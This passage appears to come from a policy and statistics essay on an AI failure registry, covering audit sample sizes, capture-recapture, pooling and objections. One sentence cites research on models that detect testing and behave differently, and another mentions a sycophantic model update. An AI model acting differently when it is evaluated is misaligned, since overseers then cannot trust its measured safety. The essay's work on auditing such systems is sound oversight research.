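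In the proposal closest to a device registry, *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, Coleman and Pencina (2025) suggest a shared registry for AI medical devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. Software at each hospital would search health records for errors and safety events, and only anonymous totals would leave the hospital. The registry would be modeled on Sentinel, the FDA's network for monitoring drugs and other medical products, in which insurers and hospitals keep their own data and answer shared queries.

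Coleman and Pencina would prefer that a company that supplies health record systems, or another data specialist, run the registry. But they object to testing laboratories whose backers sell competing products, and a record company running the registry would have the same conflict of interest because, as they note, record companies sell their own prediction tools.

No single party has all seven fields. The developer usually knows the version, and the deployer knows the task and can find out the outcome. It would probably be most practical for a public body to hold the list of versions and the usage counts, while hospitals and chatbot companies keep the scans and conversations. Independent auditors would choose the sample, examine it where the data are stored, and send only the results to the registry.

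### How many uses to audit

If auditors find k failures in a random sample of uses, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate extends by about 1.96/√k of the estimate in each direction. To estimate the rate within 20%, they need to find about 96 failures, because 1.96/√96 is about 0.2. If the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, they must check about 96,000 uses to find that many, which would take 3,200 hours at two minutes per check. An estimate within 10% would require four times as many checks, and an estimate within 50% would require only about 15,000.

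Much smaller samples provide little evidence about rates this low, even if they contain no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a safety test of 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful reply once in 2,000 prompts is only 1.3 times as likely to get a clean result as one that does so once in 1,000.

Missing outcomes can make a failure rate more uncertain than a small sample does. Suppose auditors cannot establish what happened in 1% of the 96,000 uses, and find a failure rate of 0.1% in the rest. The rate in the whole sample is then about 0.1% if none of the unresolved uses failed, and about 1.1% if all of them did. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for these limits and points out that they are not confidence intervals. They are the lowest and highest rates in the sample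 that are consistent with the checked cases, with no assumption about the unresolved ones.

### Checking likely failures more often

Auditors can save work if they have a signal that predicts which uses failed, such as a user complaint, a low confidence score or a warning from another program. Suppose a program flags 20,000 of a million uses, and these include 800 of the 1,000 failures. Auditors then check about a third of the flagged uses and one in 41 of the rest.

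| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Uses checked | 7,000 | 24,000 | 31,000 |
| Failures found | 280 | 5 | 285 |
| Estimated failures in all uses | 800 | 204 | 1,004 |

The last row multiplies the failure rate in each group's sample by the size of the group. This reweighting is needed because dividing 285 by 31,000 would give a failure rate nine times too high. The margin of error is again about 20%, with a third of the checks that a simple random sample would need.

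Auditors still check mostly unflagged uses, a huge group in which failures are rare. If they skipped this group, they would estimate 0.8 failures per 1,000 uses whether it contained 200 failures or 20,000. The group also accounts for most of the uncertainty. Five failures in the sample are consistent with about 70 to 480 in the whole group, so the true margin of error is wider above the estimate than below it.

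Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested a more refined version on a commercial model that was wrong in 0.44% of cases. They divided the cases into groups and, within each group, made those with suspicious scores more likely to be selected. With 500 checks, the estimate was about as accurate as one from 3,200 random checks. But on a small breast cancer dataset, choosing cases by score alone was no better than random sampling, because the scores predicted errors poorly.

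Concentrating checks on a small group can make the estimate worse when failures are common. Choi and colleagues grouped a model's answers to exam-style questions by how confident the model said it was. About one answer in five was wrong. With 200 checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points when the checks were divided equally among the groups, and 2.5 points when larger groups received more.

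Having a second language model grade the answers may not save human work, because people must first measure the grader's errors. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of models on text questions. Only six needed fewer human checks than direct auditing, even under favourable assumptions, and no pairing did on questions with images.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many failures both missed. Suppose users report 120 failures, the developer's own monitoring finds 80, and 24 appear on both lists. Users therefore reported 24 of the 80 failures that the developer found, or 30%. If they reported 30% of all failures, their 120 reports imply 400 in total:

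total failures = (failures on list A × failures on list B) ÷ failures on both = (120 × 80) ÷ 24 = 400

The two lists together contain 176 different failures, so 224 are on neither list. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) also gives the Chapman formula, which corrects a bias in small samples. Here the formula gives an estimated total of 391 failures, with a 95% interval of about 280 to 500.

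The calculation assumes that appearing on one list does not make a failure more likely to appear on the other, and that failures on the same list were equally easy to find. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of harm recorded in police crash reports, cites a review that found these two assumptions fail most often. They are doubtful for AI, because users and developers both tend to notice the most obvious failures. If they are wrong, the same three counts could come from 800 failures.

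| | Conspicuous | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual failures | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| On the users' list | 50 | 70 | 120 |
| On the developer's list | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| On both lists | 20 | 4 | 24 |

The overlap is large because both lists contain many conspicuous failures, so the formula gives 400, half the true number. Applying it to each column separately gives the right answer, 100 + 700 = 800, but the analyst would have to know which failures were conspicuous. Poor matching raises the estimate. If nobody noticed that six of the shared failures appeared on both lists, the overlap would fall to 18 and the estimate would be 533.

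Silent failures, which nobody can recognise from the system's output alone, reach neither list. If the system also made a thousand of these errors, the three counts and the estimate of 400 would not change.

Doerfler and colleagues replace the second list with a random sample, which is independent of the first list by design. Their example is cancer recurrence in Georgia, where reviewers read the medical records of 200 randomly chosen breast cancer patients to find recurrences that hospitals had not reported. For AI, auditors would check a random sample of uses and look for failures that nobody had reported:

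total failures = failures already reported + (unreported failures in the sample ÷ share of uses sampled)

If users have reported 120 failures and auditors find 30 unreported ones in a 10% sample, the estimated total is 120 + 30/0.1 = 420. The estimate includes silent failures if the auditors can establish the right answer.

### When the reporting fraction is known only as a range

A registry may have enough evidence to put limits on the reporting fraction even without a full audit. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimated from overlapping sources that the official record contained 62% to 81% of deaths, which implies a true toll of 1.2 to 1.6 times the recorded one.

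Dividing an AI product's reported failures by the fraction of failures that users report gives an estimate of its total failures. Suppose users report 60 failures in a million uses, and that this is between 10% and 30% of all failures. The failure rate is then between 60/0.3 and 60/0.1, or 200 and 600 per million. Chance variation in the count widens this range. The 95% Poisson interval for a count of 60 is 46 to 77, so the limits become 46/0.3 and 77/0.1, or about 150 and 770 per million.

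This range also limits comparisons. If the reporting fraction for each of two products could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, we can be sure that one fails more often only if it has more than three times as many reports per use as the other, even ignoring random variation.

If the reporting fraction could be close to zero, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes too high to be useful. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* recommends giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. A registry could adopt the same rule and, when it gives no estimate, state what evidence is missing.

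### Pooling versions and sites

Many model versions will have too few audited uses to estimate their failure rates precisely. Suppose a new version fails 4 times in 1,000 audited uses, and earlier versions averaged 1 failure per 1,000. *Inter-turbine Modelling of Wind-Farm Power using Multi-task Learning* (2025) distinguishes three ways to combine such data. With no pooling, the analyst uses only the new version's data and estimates 4 failures per 1,000, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 10.2. With complete pooling, the analyst treats all versions as identical and estimates about 1 per 1,000 if earlier use was extensive. Partial pooling gives an estimate between these two that depends on how much versions usually differ.

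In a common form of partial pooling, the earlier versions count as a fixed amount of extra data:

estimated rate = (failures + a) ÷ (uses + b)

Here a/b is the average failure rate of earlier versions and (√a)/b is the standard deviation of their true rates. If the average was 1 per 1,000 and the standard deviation was about 0.45 per 1,000, a is 5 and b is 5,000. A new version with 4 failures in 1,000 uses then has an estimated rate of (4 + 5)/(1,000 + 5,000), or 1.5 per 1,000. With 200 failures in 50,000 uses, the estimate would be 3.7 per 1,000, because the new version's own data would count for much more than the data from earlier versions.

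Partial pooling also works for hospitals, and resembles the random-effects analysis of national joint registries. It would move a small hospital's estimate towards the average, while a large hospital's estimate would depend mostly on its own results. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives a simulated example in which a standard interval missed a real difference between two models. One of the three tasks had few questions, and partial pooling reduces the noise from such small groups.

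Pooling can hide a bad update. A version with the old average failure rate would fail four or more times in 1,000 uses only about 2% of the time. When a new version fails that often, the registry should investigate it rather than rely on the pooled estimate of 1.5. The registry should also publish the unpooled count.

An old version's record is least informative after the developer retrains the model, gives it new tools or offers it to a different group of users. It is also a poor guide if the definition of failure has changed. Extensive data from the version before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, would have made the change harder to see. A registry could keep separate figures for minor and major updates. If failure rates after major updates had a standard deviation of 1 per 1,000, a would be 1 and b would be 1,000, and the estimate in the earlier example would rise from 1.5 to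 2.5.

### When one fault affects many uses

Failures of the same model often have a common cause, such as a faulty update or an unusual scanner at one hospital. A thousand scans from that hospital then provide less information about the program's general failure rate than a thousand scans from different hospitals. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = number of uses checked ÷ design effect

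Here m is the number of uses checked at each site, and ρ is the intraclass correlation. It is 0 if uses at the same site are no more alike than uses at different sites, and 1 if all uses at the same site have the same outcome. If auditors check 100 uses at each of 960 sites and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, so the 96,000 checks give about as much precision as 16,000 independent checks.

Checking more uses at the same sites hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed the number of sites divided by ρ, which is 19,200 in this example. Spreading the same 96,000 checks over more sites works better. With 10 uses from each of 9,600 sites, the design effect falls to 1.45 and the effective sample size rises to about 66,000.

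If auditors instead draw uses directly at random from a complete log, they can ignore the design effect when they estimate the failure rate for the period and sites in that log. They need to account for it if they want to predict the rate at other sites or next month. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) studied a similar problem, in which the same person wrote several texts. In simulations, accurate intervals required a correction for the number of people as well as for the effective sample size.

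Kaur points out that if a model detects it is being tested and behaves differently throughout, all the results depend on that one change, and further trials add little information. Auditing records of ordinary use reduces this risk.

Shared faults can also harm the same people repeatedly. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) considers people who apply to several employers or banks that all use the same model. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants. If three employers used different programs with independent errors, all three would wrongly reject about 1 qualified applicant in 8,000. If they used the same program and it gave the same answer each time, they would all wrongly reject 1 in 20. The failure rate per application is 5% in both cases, so a registry also needs to show which deployers use the same model.

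### Objections to a registry

Cost is a serious objection, especially for small hospitals and developers. Coleman and Pencina worry that expensive monitoring would give wealthy health systems an advantage, so they would limit monitoring to riskier devices and test stable ones less often. Counting uses is cheap for software that already keeps logs. Checking outcomes is more expensive, but the 31,000 checks in the earlier example would take about 1,000 hours at two minutes each, and every hospital that used the same version could share the result. Products that are rarely used would have to accept a less precise rate.

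Much of the privacy concern is addressed if hospitals and chatbot companies keep their own records and send the registry only totals. Auditors would still have to read some scans and conversations, but an ordinary audit should not require chatbot users' medical records. The registry would also have to withhold very small totals, because reporting a single failure at a small clinic could identify the patient.

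Developers may also object that a registry would reveal trade secrets. McKernon and colleagues recommend collecting only the information the registry needs and keeping it confidential. Calculating a failure rate does not require a model's weights or training data. How much a model is used may be commercially sensitive, but the registry could publish the failure rate and the size of the audited sample without revealing total sales.

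A developer could lower its reported failure rate by adopting a narrower definition of failure, or by counting messages instead of conversations. The registry should therefore define failure and set the unit of counting. When it changes either, auditors should grade the same sample under the old and new rules, so that readers can see how much of the change in the rate comes from the new rules. Developers could also improve a model only on the questions they expect auditors to ask. This is harder when auditors choose past real uses at random, though a developer that controls the logs could still leave some out.

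Finally, a registry could penalise companies for looking hard for their own failures, since those that invest more in detection find more violations, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes. Random audits reduce this problem because auditors look equally hard at every company's product. They can also measure what share of failures each company had already reported. Suppose two products each have 400 failures, and one developer reported 300 while the other reported 40. A count of reports would favour the second developer, but an audit would show that the products failed equally often and that the first developer was much better at finding them.

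Regulators could encourage honest reporting by fining companies for missing or false records instead of for the failures they disclose. Honest companies would still have reason to stay out of a voluntary registry, because joining would put them at a disadvantage if competitors with worse products did not join. The strongest argument for compulsory participation is that it would remove this disadvantage.
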